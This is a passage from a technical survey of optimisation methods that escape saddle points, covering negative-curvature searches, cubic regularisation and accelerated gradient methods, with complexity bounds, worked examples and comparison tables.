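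The method reaches its target within O(max(ε⁻², γ⁻³)) iterations, and the probability of needing more falls exponentially with the number of iterations. This count is consistent with the ε⁻³ lower bound because it leaves out the samples needed to make each estimate accurate enough. Errors in the estimates also limit the method's accuracy, so ε and γ cannot be smaller than levels set by those errors.

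## Finding and following directions of negative curvature

An algorithm can escape a saddle by computing a direction of negative curvature and stepping along it, instead of relying on noise. This guarantees a larger decrease at each saddle than a random perturbation does, but the algorithm has to search for the direction first.

### The negative curvature step

Let v be a unit vector with vᵀ∇²f(x)v ≤ −γ, and choose its sign so that ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ ≤ 0. The gradient term then cannot raise f, so by the Taylor bound behind the definition of an approximate local minimum, a step of length s along v changes f by at most −γs²/2 + ρs³/6. With s = γ/ρ, f falls by at least γ³/(3ρ²). Since f can fall by at most Δ, the algorithm takes at most 3ρ²Δ/γ³ such steps. To choose the sign, it can compute ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ or compare f at x + sv and x − sv. If it has only noisy gradients, a random sign gives the same decrease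 on average, because the gradient terms for the two signs cancel.

A search usually finds only an approximate direction, with curvature −cγ for some c below 1. A step of length cγ/ρ then lowers f by at least c³γ³/(3ρ²), so halving the curvature reduces the guaranteed decrease by a factor of eight.

For γ = √(ρε), an exact direction guarantees a decrease of ⅓√(ε³/ρ). The corresponding decrease in Jin and colleagues' proof for perturbed gradient descent is √(ε³/ρ)/(50χ³), where χ is the logarithmic factor. In the earlier example with a million variables, χ was about 107, so this decrease is about 20 million times smaller than the one with an exact direction.

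### Searching without the Hessian

The Hessian of a function of a million variables has 10¹² entries, but the search needs only its products with vectors. Automatic differentiation can compute ∇²f(x)v as the gradient of the scalar function ⟨∇f(x), v⟩, at a small multiple of the cost of one gradient. The difference of two gradients also gives an approximation,

∇²f(x)v ≈ (∇f(x + qv) − ∇f(x))/q,

with an error of at most ½ρq when v has length one.

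The power method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at x and η ≤ 1/ℓ. The direction of lowest curvature gradually dominates, as it does in gradient descent near a saddle. If H has an eigenvalue of −γ or lower, about (ℓ/γ)·ln(d/δ²) products are enough to find a direction with curvature −γ/2 or lower with probability 1 − δ, according to *First-order Stochastic Algorithms for Escaping From Saddle Points in Almost Linear Time* (Xu, Jin and Yang, 2017).

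The Lanczos method uses the same products but picks the direction of lowest curvature among all combinations of the vectors computed so far. This reduces the number of products to about √(ℓ/γ) times a logarithm of d, and in exact arithmetic the method never needs more than d.

The square root comes from a property of polynomials, which Allen-Zhu and Li (2017), in *Neon2*, use to build their own search. They replace H by

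M = (1 − 3γ/(4ℓ))I − H/ℓ.

M maps eigenvalues of H above −3γ/4 to values between −1 and 1, and those below −γ to values above 1 + γ/(4ℓ). Each multiplication by M therefore amplifies the wanted directions, those with curvature below −γ, by at least 1 + γ/(4ℓ) and does not amplify those with curvature above −3γ/4. Like powers, Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1], but at 1 + γ/(4ℓ) they grow faster, by a factor of about 1 + √(γ/(2ℓ)) with each extra degree. For γ/ℓ = 0.01, amplifying the wanted component a millionfold takes about 5,500 multiplications by M using powers and about 205 using Chebyshev polynomials.

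### An example in two dimensions

Zhang and Li (2021), in *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm*, test their method on

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁⁴/16 − x₁²/2 + 9x₂²/8.

The origin is a saddle with curvatures −1 and 2.25, and the minima are at (±2, 0), where f = −1. For |x₁| ≤ 2, the constants ℓ = 2.25 and ρ = 3 are valid.

Suppose we run the power method at the origin with η = 0.4, starting from the unfavourable vector (0.1, 1). Each product multiplies the first component by 1.4 and the second by 0.1, so the vector becomes (0.14, 0.1) and then (0.196, 0.01). The curvature along it falls from 2.2 to 0.1 and then to −0.99. If we compute the products from gradient differences with q = 0.1, the error in each is at most 0.0025 for a vector of length one.

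A step of length γ/ρ = 1/3 along the x₁-axis then lowers f by 0.055, more than the guaranteed 1/27 ≈ 0.037. From there the gradient is large enough for ordinary gradient descent to continue to a minimum.

### From stationary points to approximate local minima

When a search uses gradient differences, the errors could build up from one product to the next. Xu and colleagues analysed this for a procedure they call NEON, which starts from a short random vector u and repeats

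u ← u − η(∇f(x + u) − ∇f(x)).

Gradient descent on f̂(u) = f(x + u) − f(x) − ⟨∇f(x), u⟩, which is f with its slope at x removed, approximates a power method for finding a direction of negative curvature. At an exact saddle ∇f(x) = 0, so it takes the same steps as perturbed gradient descent after a random displacement. Perturbed gradient descent therefore already runs an approximate power method, but it does not use the direction that the method finds.

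Removing the slope lets NEON search at any point, even where the gradient is not zero. It also provides a test of the result. Since f̂(u) ≥ ½uᵀHu − ρ‖u‖³/6, a short vector u with a sufficiently negative f̂(u) must be a direction of negative curvature. If no such u appears within about ℓ/γ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, then with high probability no eigenvalue of H is below −γ. Adding momentum reduces the number of steps to about √(ℓ/γ).

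The curvature that NEON is guaranteed to find is weak, at most γ/2,592 in absolute value, divided by a logarithmic factor. NEON did much better when Xu and colleagues tested it on a classification problem with 5,000 features, where its results were indistinguishable from those of the power method with exact Hessian-vector products.

Neon2, which followed two weeks later, finds a direction with curvature −γ/2 or lower using about √(ℓ/γ) gradients times a squared logarithm. It computes the Chebyshev polynomials from gradient differences. Their coefficients grow exponentially with the degree, so small errors could grow just as fast, but Allen-Zhu and Li use a recurrence that keeps the errors small.

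For functions that average a loss over many examples, one version of Neon2 updates u with one random example at a time, evaluating that example's gradient at both x + u and x. This takes about ℓ²/γ² stochastic gradients, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. NEON takes about γ⁻³ because it computes every gradient on a large fixed sample.

Both procedures can upgrade a method that finds only stationary points. The combined algorithm runs that method until the gradient norm is at most ε, and then searches for negative curvature. If it finds a direction, it takes a step along it and resumes the original method, and otherwise it returns the current point. With Neon2 and plain gradient descent, the total number of gradients is of order

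ℓΔ/ε² + √(ℓ/γ) · ρ²Δ/γ³

up to logarithms. When γ = √(ρε), the second term grows only like ε^(−7/4), so for small ε most of the bound comes from the ordinary gradient steps. With all constants equal to 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the two terms are 10⁸ and 10⁷.

The same construction with SGD takes about ε⁻⁴ + ε⁻²γ⁻³ + γ⁻⁵ stochastic gradients. The middle term arises because the algorithm has to estimate the gradient norm from about ε⁻² samples after each of up to γ⁻³ escapes. For γ ≥ ε^(2/3), the total is still of order ε⁻⁴, the same as the number of stochastic gradients SGD takes to find a stationary point.

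Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the combined algorithm can never be faster than the method it starts from. A method that avoids saddles along the way, instead of stopping at each one, could be faster.

### A single-loop version

Zhang and Li object that the earlier procedures run one loop inside another and have many settings to tune. Their own search at a point x̃ starts from a random vector y and repeats

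y ← y − (‖y‖/(ℓr)) · (∇f(x̃ + r·y/‖y‖) − ∇f(x̃)).

This is the power method with η = 1/ℓ. The method always evaluates the new gradient at the same small distance r from x̃, so the approximation error stays small relative to y however much y grows. After

T = (8ℓ/√(ρε)) · ln((ℓ/δ₀)·√(d/(πρε)))

steps, the curvature along y is at most −√(ρε)/4 with probability at least 1 − δ₀. A step of length ¼√(ε/ρ) in that direction then lowers f by at least √(ε³/ρ)/384. If f falls by less, the algorithm returns x̃.

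Perturbed gradient descent also takes about log d steps per escape, but its guaranteed decrease shrinks like 1/log³ d. Here the decrease does not depend on d, so the total number of steps grows like log d instead of log⁴ d. For the earlier example with d = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁴, δ = 0.01 and ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1, T is about 28,000 and the algorithm escapes at most 384 million times. The bound is therefore about 10¹³ steps, compared with 5 × 10¹⁸ for perturbed gradient descent.

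However, the theory requires r to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ in this example. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so if the coordinates of x̃ are of order one, a computer would round x̃ + r·y/‖y‖ to x̃ and the gradient difference would be zero. In practice r has to be much larger than the proof allows, or the program has to compute Hessian-vector products by automatic differentiation.

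Zhang and Li tested their method on the two-dimensional function with r = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 300 random starts. After 30 steps, more than 95% of the runs had lowered f by more than 0.9. With perturbed gradient descent, fewer than 60% had done so after 90 steps.

### Cubic regularisation

The methods so far switch between gradient steps and negative curvature steps. Newton's method instead uses the gradient g and the Hessian H in every step. It moves to the critical point of the quadratic model ⟨g, h⟩ + ½hᵀHh, where h is the step. Near a strict saddle of f, H has a negative eigenvalue, so the model has no minimum, and its critical point is close to the saddle. In the two-dimensional example, one Newton step from (0.1, 0.1) lands at about (−0.0005, 0).

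Nesterov and Polyak (2006), in *Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance*, add a cubic penalty and move to the global minimiser h of

m(h) = ⟨g, h⟩ + ½hᵀHh + (ρ/6)‖h‖³.

By Taylor's theorem, f(x + h) ≤ f(x) + m(h), so lowering the model lowers f at least as much. From (0.1, 0.1), with ρ = 3, this step moves to about (0.85, 0.03) and lowers f from 0.006 to −0.33. At an exact saddle with lowest curvature −γ, the minimiser is a negative curvature step of length 2γ/ρ.

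A vector h minimises the model exactly when, for λ = ½ρ‖h‖,

(H + λI)h = −g and H + λI has no negative eigenvalue.

Three inequalities follow.

- **The value falls.** Multiplying the equation by h gives ⟨g, h⟩ = −hᵀHh − ½ρ‖h‖³, and the eigenvalue condition gives hᵀHh ≥ −½ρ‖h‖³. Substituting both into m shows that m(h) ≤ −ρ‖h‖³/12.
- **The new gradient is small if the step is short.** The vector g + Hh has length ½ρ‖h‖², and the gradient at x + h differs from it by at most ½ρ‖h‖². Hence ‖∇f(x + h)‖ ≤ ρ‖h‖².
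- **So is any new negative curvature.** No eigenvalue of H is below −½ρ‖h‖, and the Hessian changes by at most ρ‖h‖ during the step, so no eigenvalue at x + h is below −(3/2)ρ‖h‖.

If x + h is not an approximate local minimum, one of the last two inequalities implies that ‖h‖ exceeds ⅔√(ε/ρ). The first inequality then implies that f falls by more than (2/81)√(ε³/ρ). The method therefore finds an approximate local minimum within about 41√ρΔ/ε^(3/2) iterations. *Adaptive Stochastic Optimization* (2020) points out that this proof has to use the gradient at the next iterate, instead of the current one, to measure progress.

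The bound contains neither d nor ℓ, and its exponent is the best possible for methods that use second derivatives, as Zhou (2026) recalls in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*. The method also keeps the quadratic convergence of Newton's method near a minimum whose Hessian eigenvalues are all positive, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work.

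However, each iteration needs the whole Hessian, and finding the minimiser takes about as long as multiplying two d × d matrices, which requires on the order of d³ operations with the standard algorithm. For a million variables, that is 10¹⁸ operations per iteration.

### Solving the cubic model with Hessian-vector products

Agarwal, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Finding Approximate Local Minima Faster than Gradient Descent*, avoid this computation by minimising the model only approximately. They show that the number of iterations remains of order ε^(−3/2) if each step achieves at least 1/3,000 of the best possible decrease in the model and some extra conditions hold near the end.

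The main task is to find λ. The algorithm starts with a λ large enough that the solution v of (H + λI)v = −g is shorter than the required length 2λ/ρ, then lowers λ step by step. If v becomes longer than 2λ/ρ, a binary search finds a λ at which the two lengths are nearly equal, and v is then close to the exact minimiser.

But v can stay too short until H + λI is almost singular. At an exact saddle, for example, g = 0, so v = 0 for every such λ. When v stays too short, the algorithm computes an approximate eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue of H and scales it to length λ/(2ρ). It then moves along this vector or v, whichever gives the lower value of the model.

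The algorithm never lets the lowest eigenvalue of H + λI fall much below √(ρε), so each linear system is a convex problem with a condition number of order ℓ/√(ρε). Accelerated gradient descent solves it in about the square root of that many Hessian-vector products, and the eigenvector takes a similar number. One iteration thus needs about √ℓ/(ρε)^(1/4) products, and the whole run needs about

√ℓ·ρ^(1/4)·Δ/ε^(7/4).

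This improved even on the ε⁻² bound for finding a stationary point with gradient descent. Accelerated gradient methods have since reached the same exponent using only gradients. The constants in the proof are very large, though. The algorithm stops when the model decreases by less than √(ε³/ρ)/c, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that c = 2.4 million suffices.

### Comparison with random perturbation

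| Method | What it computes | Growth of the bound as ε shrinks | Dependence on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed gradient descent | gradients | ε⁻² | log⁴ d |
| Zhang and Li, with plain gradient descent | gradients | ε⁻² | log d |
| Neon2 with plain gradient descent | gradients | ε⁻² | log² d, only in the smaller ε^(−7/4) term |
| Agarwal and colleagues | gradients and Hessian-vector products | ε^(−7/4) | logarithmic |
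| Cubic regularisation | full Hessians | ε^(−3/2) iterations | about d³ operations per iteration |

Computing a full Hessian takes about d Hessian-vector products. If we ignore constants and count only these products, exact cubic regularisation therefore needs fewer of them than the method of Agarwal and colleagues only when d is below about ε^(−1/4), which is 10 for ε = 10⁻⁴.

An explicit direction v has a practical advantage over a random displacement, because one more Hessian-vector product gives vᵀHv and confirms that the curvature along v is negative. If the search finds no such direction, the conclusion that H has no eigenvalue below −γ is only probabilistic, as it is for perturbed gradient descent.

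Both approaches use ℓ and ρ to set their parameters, but a negative curvature method can adapt more easily. Once it has a direction, it can try several step lengths and keep the one that gives the lowest f. Cubic regularisation can adjust its penalty in a similar way. *Parameter-Free Cubic-Regularized Newton Method* (2026) halves the penalty at the start of each iteration, raises it when a trial step fails, and keeps the ε^(−3/2) rate without requiring the value of ρ.

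*A Line-Search Descent Algorithm for Strict Saddle Functions with Complexity Guarantees* (O'Neill and Wright, 2020) identifies a further difficulty with perturbation in low-rank matrix problems. Fast convergence requires perturbing at the right time, and the threshold for doing so depends on the singular values of the unknown solution. The paper's method estimates the key parameter as it runs. It uses the estimate to predict whether the iterate is near a solution, in a region of negative curvature, or where the gradient is large, and lowers the estimate after a wrong prediction. The amount of computation then grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

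The power and Lanczos methods still depend on a random starting vector. In the two-dimensional example, the power method started at (0, 1) would never find the x₁-axis, because the vector's first component would stay at zero. According to *A MINRES-based Linesearch Algorithm for Nonconvex Optimization with Non-positive Curvature Detection* (2026), the Newton-CG method of Royer and colleagues uses random vectors to estimate the lowest eigenvalue only when the gradient is small. A full eigenvalue decomposition needs no random start, but it takes about d³ operations.

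### A deterministic method that penalises negative curvature

Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, use the eigenvalues in a different way. They change the function so that its strict saddles are no longer critical points. The new function is

Φ(x) = f(x) + ½β² Σᵢ ψ(λᵢ(x))², with ψ(λ) = ½(√(λ² + μ²) − λ),

where the λᵢ(x) are the Hessian eigenvalues at x and μ is small. The penalty is close to zero where all the eigenvalues are positive, and it grows with the amount of negative curvature. At a saddle with one negative eigenvalue λ, the gradient of Φ is approximately −β²|λ|∇λ. It points away from the places where λ is higher, so moving against it reduces the negative curvature.

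The method follows −∇Φ in continuous time, at a speed that makes Φ fall at a rate the user selects. Mudrik and colleagues prove that it converges to a point with no negative Hessian eigenvalue and a gradient of order β²dμ, under these conditions:

- f has four continuous derivatives, and the set where f ≤ c is closed and bounded for every c.
- At every strict saddle, the lowest eigenvalue is not repeated and its gradient ∇λ is not zero.
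- ∇Φ does not vanish before the path reaches its target.
- The weight β is below a threshold that depends on f.
- The starting point lies outside an exceptional set of measure zero.

Mudrik and colleagues call the condition on ∇λ generic, but it fails in simple symmetric cases. In the running example, the lowest eigenvalue near the saddle is 3y² − 1, whose gradient is zero at the origin, so the origin is still a critical point of Φ. On the quadratic pieces of Du and colleagues' function, the Hessian is constant, so the penalty does not change the path of plain gradient flow.

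Mudrik and colleagues tested the method by finding the leading eigenvector of a 50 × 50 matrix, with 2,000 random starts per setting. When the two largest eigenvalues differed by 0.001, the method succeeded from every start within 10 units of time, while gradient flow succeeded from only 53% of starts within 1,000 units. But these times do not measure computation, because the speed of the path grows without limit as ∇Φ shrinks, each evaluation of ∇Φ requires an eigenvalue decomposition, and the theorem does not bound the number of steps a discrete version would need.

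## Momentum and acceleration near saddles

Momentum methods add a fraction of the previous step to each gradient descent step, so the steps grow while successive gradients point the same way. Near a saddle with curvature −γ, this cuts the escape time from about ℓ/γ steps for gradient descent to about √(ℓ/γ), with a logarithmic factor in both cases. It also cuts the total number of gradient queries from order ε⁻² to order ε^(−7/4).

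### Growth at a quadratic saddle

Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which dates from 1983, is the iteration

yₜ = xₜ + (1 − θ)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁),
xₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η∇f(yₜ),

where θ, between 0 and 1, acts like friction. Setting θ = 1 gives plain gradient descent. Polyak's older heavy-ball method differs only in that it takes the gradient at xₜ instead of yₜ.

Let aₜ be the component of xₜ, measured from the saddle, along a direction of curvature −γ. Then

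aₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηγ)((2 − θ)aₜ − (1 − θ)aₜ₋₁).

Substituting aₜ = (1 + s)ᵗ shows that, for small ηγ, the growth rate s satisfies

s² + θs ≈ ηγ.

Without momentum, s = ηγ. If θ is at most of order √(ηγ), s is of order √(ηγ), which is much larger. With η = 1/ℓ, the component therefore grows by a constant factor in about √(ℓ/γ) steps.

With ℓ = 1, γ = 0.01 and η = 1, plain gradient descent multiplies the component by 1.01 per step and takes about 230 steps for a tenfold increase. Momentum with θ = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.067 per step and takes about 35 steps. In the earlier example, where the component grows from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², momentum starting from rest takes about 146 steps instead of 930. By the equation for s, momentum multiplies the growth rate by at most about 1/θ.

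Momentum also helps on gentle slopes. If the gradient has constant length g, plain gradient descent moves a distance ηgt in t steps, while gradient descent with momentum moves about ½ηgt², as long as t is below 1/θ.

However, momentum does not restore a coordinate that has already shrunk. For the function of Du and colleagues with L = e, γ = 1 and η = 1/(4L), if we ignore friction and the joins, each step multiplies a waiting coordinate by 0.71 and a growing one by 1.65. By this rough calculation, the total time grows by a factor of about 1.7 at each saddle, compared with 5.1 without momentum, so it is still exponential in d.

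Momentum can also shorten plateaus at saddles that are not strict. When the six weights in the earlier product all start at 0.1, gradient descent with η = 0.1 takes about 25,000 steps to leave the origin. With momentum and no friction, their common value w follows d²w/dt² ≈ w⁵, where one unit of time is 1/√η steps, and escapes in about 380 steps. With θ = 0.1, momentum speeds up the escape at most about tenfold, so it still takes at least about 2,500 steps.

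### Why the usual proof fails

The descent lemma does not cover accelerated steps, because momentum can carry the iterate past the bottom of a valley and up the other side. Proofs for convex functions instead track a quantity that involves the global minimiser. The algorithm cannot compute that quantity, and the proofs rely on convexity.

Two methods from 2017 solve the problem. One checks for evidence that the function is not convex, and the other tracks the sum of the function value and a kinetic energy.

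### Convex until proven guilty

Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Convex Until Proven Guilty*, run the accelerated method as if the function were convex and check whether it makes the progress that convexity would guarantee. Each round starts at a point p and works on the function

f̂(x) = f(x) + α‖x − p‖², with α = 2√(ρε).

The added term raises every Hessian eigenvalue by 2α. If f has no curvature below −α, then f̂ is strongly convex with constant α, and accelerated descent must shrink the gradient of f̂ by a constant factor about every √(ℓ/α) steps.

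If progress falls behind this schedule, or f̂ rises above its starting value, then f̂ cannot be strongly convex. The algorithm searches the points it has already computed for a pair u, v that violates the defining inequality of strong convexity. Subtracting the added term from that inequality leaves

f(u) < f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ − ½α‖u − v‖².

So f has curvature below −α somewhere on the segment between u and v, and the algorithm has found a direction of negative curvature without an eigenvector search.

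A round can lower f in three ways:

- If the method finds no violation, it reaches a point where the gradient of f̂ is at most ε/10. If the gradient of f there still exceeds ε, the iterate must have moved at least 9ε/(20α) from p, and f has fallen by at least ε²/(5α).
- If the method finds a violating pair less than α/(2ρ) apart, it tries a step of length α/ρ from u in both directions along the line through u and v. The better one lowers f by at least α³/(12ρ²).
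- If u and v are further apart, one of the points already computed is lower than p by at least α³/(64ρ²).

For α = 2√(ρε), each of these decreases is at least √(ε³/ρ)/10. The method therefore needs about 10√ρΔ/ε^(3/2) rounds. Each round takes about √(ℓ/α) steps, or √ℓ/(ρε)^(1/4), times a logarithm. Multiplying the two gives

√ℓ·ρ^(1/4)·Δ/ε^(7/4), times log(1/ε).

The method is deterministic, and its bound does not contain d, but it guarantees only an ε-stationary point. If it starts at a saddle, it stops immediately. Carmon and colleagues note that adding an eigenvector search would give an approximate local minimum, but would introduce randomness, Hessian-vector products and a factor of log d.

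Their own 2016 method already had these features. It combines accelerated descent with a Lanczos search and finds an approximate local minimum with probability 1 − δ using about ε^(−7/4)·log(d/(δε)) gradients and Hessian-vector products.

If the third derivatives of f are also Lipschitz, a small change to the 2017 method lowers the rate to ε^(−5/3), again times a logarithm. The changed method compares steps in opposite directions, so the cubic terms in the Taylor expansion cancel and the method can take longer steps. A curvature step then lowers f by order α² instead of α³. Setting α to order ε^(2/3) balances this decrease against ε²/α, which gives about ε^(−4/3) rounds of ε^(−1/3) steps each.

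### Function value plus kinetic energy

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2017), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent*, apply the accelerated method directly to f. They track

Eₜ = f(xₜ) + ‖vₜ‖²/(2η), where vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

The idea comes from the limit of small steps, in which the iterate moves like a particle with friction c:

d²x/dt² + c·dx/dt + ∇f(x) = 0.

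Multiplying the equation of motion by dx/dt shows that f + ½‖dx/dt‖² falls at the rate c‖dx/dt‖², whether or not f is convex, so f can increase only while the particle loses speed.

With steps of finite size, the energy E can rise where f is very non-convex. For example, let f(x) = −0.2x², η = ¼ and θ = 0.025, and suppose the iterate is at x = −1 with velocity 1/0.975 towards the origin. The next step takes it to the maximum at zero, which raises f from −0.2 to 0 and E from 1.90 to 2.

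To rule this out, the algorithm checks the inequality

f(xₜ) > f(yₜ) + ⟨∇f(yₜ), xₜ − yₜ⟩ − ½β‖xₜ − yₜ‖², with β = √(ρε)/4.

If the condition holds, the accelerated step lowers E by at least θ‖vₜ‖²/(2η) + η‖∇f(yₜ)‖²/4. If it fails, f bends sharply downwards between xₜ and yₜ, and the algorithm resets the velocity to zero. When the velocity is large, the reset alone removes enough kinetic energy. When it is small, the algorithm also moves a distance √(ε/ρ)/16 forwards or backwards along vₜ, whichever gives the lower value of f. Each reset lowers E by more than the proof requires for a whole round.

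Like perturbed gradient descent, the algorithm also adds a small random displacement when the gradient norm is at most ε. With κ = ℓ/√(ρε), it uses η = 1/(4ℓ), θ = 1/(4√κ) and a waiting time of about √κ steps, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

These settings give the same rate. Suppose T accelerated steps lower E by less than F. Then the squared step lengths add up to at most 2ηF/θ, so the iterate stays within √(2ηTF/θ) of where it started. If F is of order √(ε³/ρ), and T and 1/θ are of order √κ, this distance is of order √(ε/ρ), over which f is again nearly quadratic.

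If the curvature in some direction is below −√(ρε), the iterate's component along the direction of lowest curvature grows by a constant factor about every √κ steps. By the two-run argument for perturbed gradient descent, few random displacements then fail to escape. If the gradient has length ε along a nearly flat direction, √κ steps with η = 1/ℓ move the iterate about ½√(ε/ρ) and lower f by about ½√(ε³/ρ). Plain gradient descent needs on the order of κ steps to move as far.

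The method soon brings the gradient close to zero in steep, upward-curving directions, so a large gradient there does little to lower the energy. Jin and colleagues use this to show that if the gradient stays large throughout a round, much of it must eventually lie in the other directions, where it lowers the energy.

Ignoring logarithms, the method needs about √ρ·Δ/ε^(3/2) rounds of √κ steps each, which again gives √ℓ·ρ^(1/4)·Δ/ε^(7/4). With κ steps per round, the total would be ℓΔ/ε², the rate of gradient descent. The accelerated method is randomised, and with probability at least 1 − δ, one of its iterates is an approximate local minimum. Its full bound contains the sixth power of a logarithm of d, 1/ε and 1/δ. It was the first method to reach the faster rate using only gradients and no inner loop.

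### Restarts without the logarithm

Jin and colleagues asked whether the curvature step was necessary. Li and Lin (2022), in *Restarted Nonconvex Accelerated Gradient Descent*, showed that resetting the velocity is enough. Their method counts the steps k since the last restart and restarts from rest when

k · Σ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖² > ε/ρ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the iterate stays within √(ε/ρ) of the round's starting point until the method restarts. Each round that ends in a restart lowers f by at least ⅞√(ε³/ρ). If about √κ/2 steps pass without a restart, the method stops and returns an average of the points yₜ from that round.

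Averaging the iterates removes the logarithm because the method does not need extra steps for the final iterate to settle. As in Fang and colleagues' version of SGD, the average point has a small gradient because f is nearly quadratic in this region.

The method uses at most √ℓ·ρ^(1/4)·Δ/ε^(7/4) gradient evaluations and guarantees a gradient norm of at most 82ε. It is deterministic and finds only stationary points. Li and Lin also prove the same rate for a restarted heavy-ball method, with a gradient norm of at most 242ε, even though the known bounds for heavy-ball on general convex functions are worse than those for Nesterov's method.

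To find an approximate local minimum, they add a random displacement at some restarts. This brings back the sixth power of the logarithm, and they conjecture that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable for this target.

With the theoretical restart threshold, the method may restart so often that it behaves almost like gradient descent. Li and Lin therefore propose starting with a much larger threshold and lowering it over time. The algorithm discards any round that does not lower f enough, which keeps the ε^(−7/4) rate.

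### Methods that estimate their own constants

All the methods so far need ε to set the friction, and their rates assume known values of ℓ and ρ. Marumo and Takeda (2022), in *Parameter-free accelerated gradient descent for nonconvex minimization*, removed all three requirements. Estimating ρ is the hard part, because the usual inequalities that contain it also contain the Hessian. They use the error bound for the trapezoidal rule instead:

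f(x) − f(y) ≤ ½⟨∇f(x) + ∇f(y), x − y⟩ + ρ‖x − y‖³/12.

Everything in this inequality except ρ comes from function values and gradients. After each step, the algorithm computes the smallest ρ that satisfies both this inequality and a similar one for gradients.

The momentum factor after k steps is k/(k + 1), which requires no constants. The algorithm restarts with a larger estimate of ℓ if f has not fallen enough, and with a smaller or equal one if the iterate has moved too far. It is deterministic and finds an ε-stationary point in order ε^(−7/4) queries, with no logarithmic factor. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, it converged for every combination of initial guesses for ℓ and ρ that Marumo and Takeda tried.

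Restarts discard accumulated speed, and they can make the output jump when the starting point changes slightly. *A restart-free accelerated algorithm for nonconvex minimization* (Ushiyama and Sato, June 2026) replaces them with velocity control, which slows the iterate without stopping it when its speed passes a threshold. The paper's two methods are deterministic and find ε-stationary points in order ε^(−7/4) queries.

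One version needs ℓ and ρ, but not ε. Its last iterate is a differentiable function of the starting point, which is useful when the optimiser is part of a larger system trained by gradients. The other version estimates ℓ and ρ as it runs, and it beat existing parameter-free methods on some test problems.

Both versions come from an equation of motion in which friction falls like t^(−1/7). At time t, the guaranteed gradient norm ε is of order t^(−4/7), so the friction is of order ε^(1/4), the same dependence on ε as in the methods of Jin and colleagues and Li and Lin. The schedule thus adjusts the friction to the accuracy reached so far. Ushiyama and Sato also describe independent work by Hermant and colleagues, who avoid restarts by drawing the momentum parameters at random.

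### Rates, targets and randomness

| Method | Queries, as ε shrinks | Guaranteed target | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | ε⁻² | ε-stationary point | no |
| Perturbed gradient descent | ε⁻² · log⁴ | approximate local minimum | yes |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2016, with Hessian-vector products | ε^(−7/4) · log | approximate local minimum | yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues, with Hessian-vector products | ε^(−7/4) · log | approximate local minimum | yes |
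| Carmon and colleagues, 2017 | ε^(−7/4) · log | ε-stationary point | no |
| Jin and colleagues | ε^(−7/4) · log⁶ | approximate local minimum | yes |
| Li and Lin, restarted | ε^(−7/4) | ε-stationary point | no |
| Li and Lin, restarted and perturbed | ε^(−7/4) · log⁶ | approximate local minimum | yes |
| Marumo and Takeda | ε^(−7/4) | ε-stationary point | no |
| Ushiyama and Sato, both versions | ε^(−7/4) | ε-stationary point | no |

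Every method in the table that guarantees an approximate local minimum uses randomness. The deterministic accelerated methods may quickly leave a saddle that they approach off-centre, but they can also stop at one.

Among bounds that don't depend on the dimension d, 7/4 is the best possible exponent for methods that use only function values and gradients. Zhou proved this for deterministic methods, and *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to randomised ones. In low dimension, a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from gradients, can do better. Its bound of d^(1/4)·ε^(−13/8) is smaller than ε^(−7/4) when d is below ε^(−1/2), which is 100 for ε = 10⁻⁴.

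### When the gain is too small to matter

With ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the rates are 10⁸ for plain gradient descent and 10⁷ with acceleration, up to constants and logarithms. The gain is √κ = √ℓ/(ρε)^(1/4), so it grows slowly as ε shrinks. With the same constants, it is about threefold at ε = 0.01, and a hundredfold gain requires ε = 10⁻⁸, where even the accelerated rate is 10¹⁴. A larger ρ reduces the gain, which disappears when ε is close to ℓ²/ρ.

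The constants in the proofs can outweigh a tenfold gain. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the explicit bound of Carmon and colleagues is about 5 × 10⁹ gradients, compared with 2 × 10⁸ for gradient descent. It is smaller only when ε is below about 10⁻¹¹. Li and Lin's bound has no large constant in front, but at ε = 10⁻⁴ it only guarantees a gradient norm of 82 × 10⁻⁴. Guaranteeing 10⁻⁴ requires a smaller ε, which raises the bound from 10⁷ to about 2 × 10¹⁰.

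For a million variables and a failure probability of 0.01, the sixth power of the logarithm in Jin and colleagues' accelerated bound is about 4 × 10⁸, while the fourth power of the logarithm in the bound for perturbed gradient descent is about 2 × 10⁶. Constants aside, the accelerated bound is then about 24 times larger.

These are worst-case guarantees, and momentum can help much more in practice. Carmon and colleagues tested their 2017 method on 1,000 random regression problems with 30 variables and many outliers. It needed fewer steps than gradient descent or accelerated descent with restarts, but more than nonlinear conjugate gradient, an older method. A version that detected negative curvature but did not use it was slower, which suggests that saddles caused the delays.

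They also trained a small network on handwritten digits. Their method again clearly outperformed gradient descent, but it never detected negative curvature, so this speed-up did not come from using curvature to escape saddles. The method needs exact gradients, which makes it unsuitable for large networks. The ε^(−3.5) lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues also applies to ordinary momentum methods that use noisy gradients from fresh samples.

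## How many gradient queries any method needs

Accelerated gradient methods find a point with a small gradient in about ε^(−7/4) queries. Three papers from 2026 proved that this exponent is the best possible in high dimension, whether or not the method uses randomness. Their proofs build functions on which every gradient method is slow, whereas the function that Du and colleagues built exponentially delays plain gradient descent but not its perturbed version.

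### The query model

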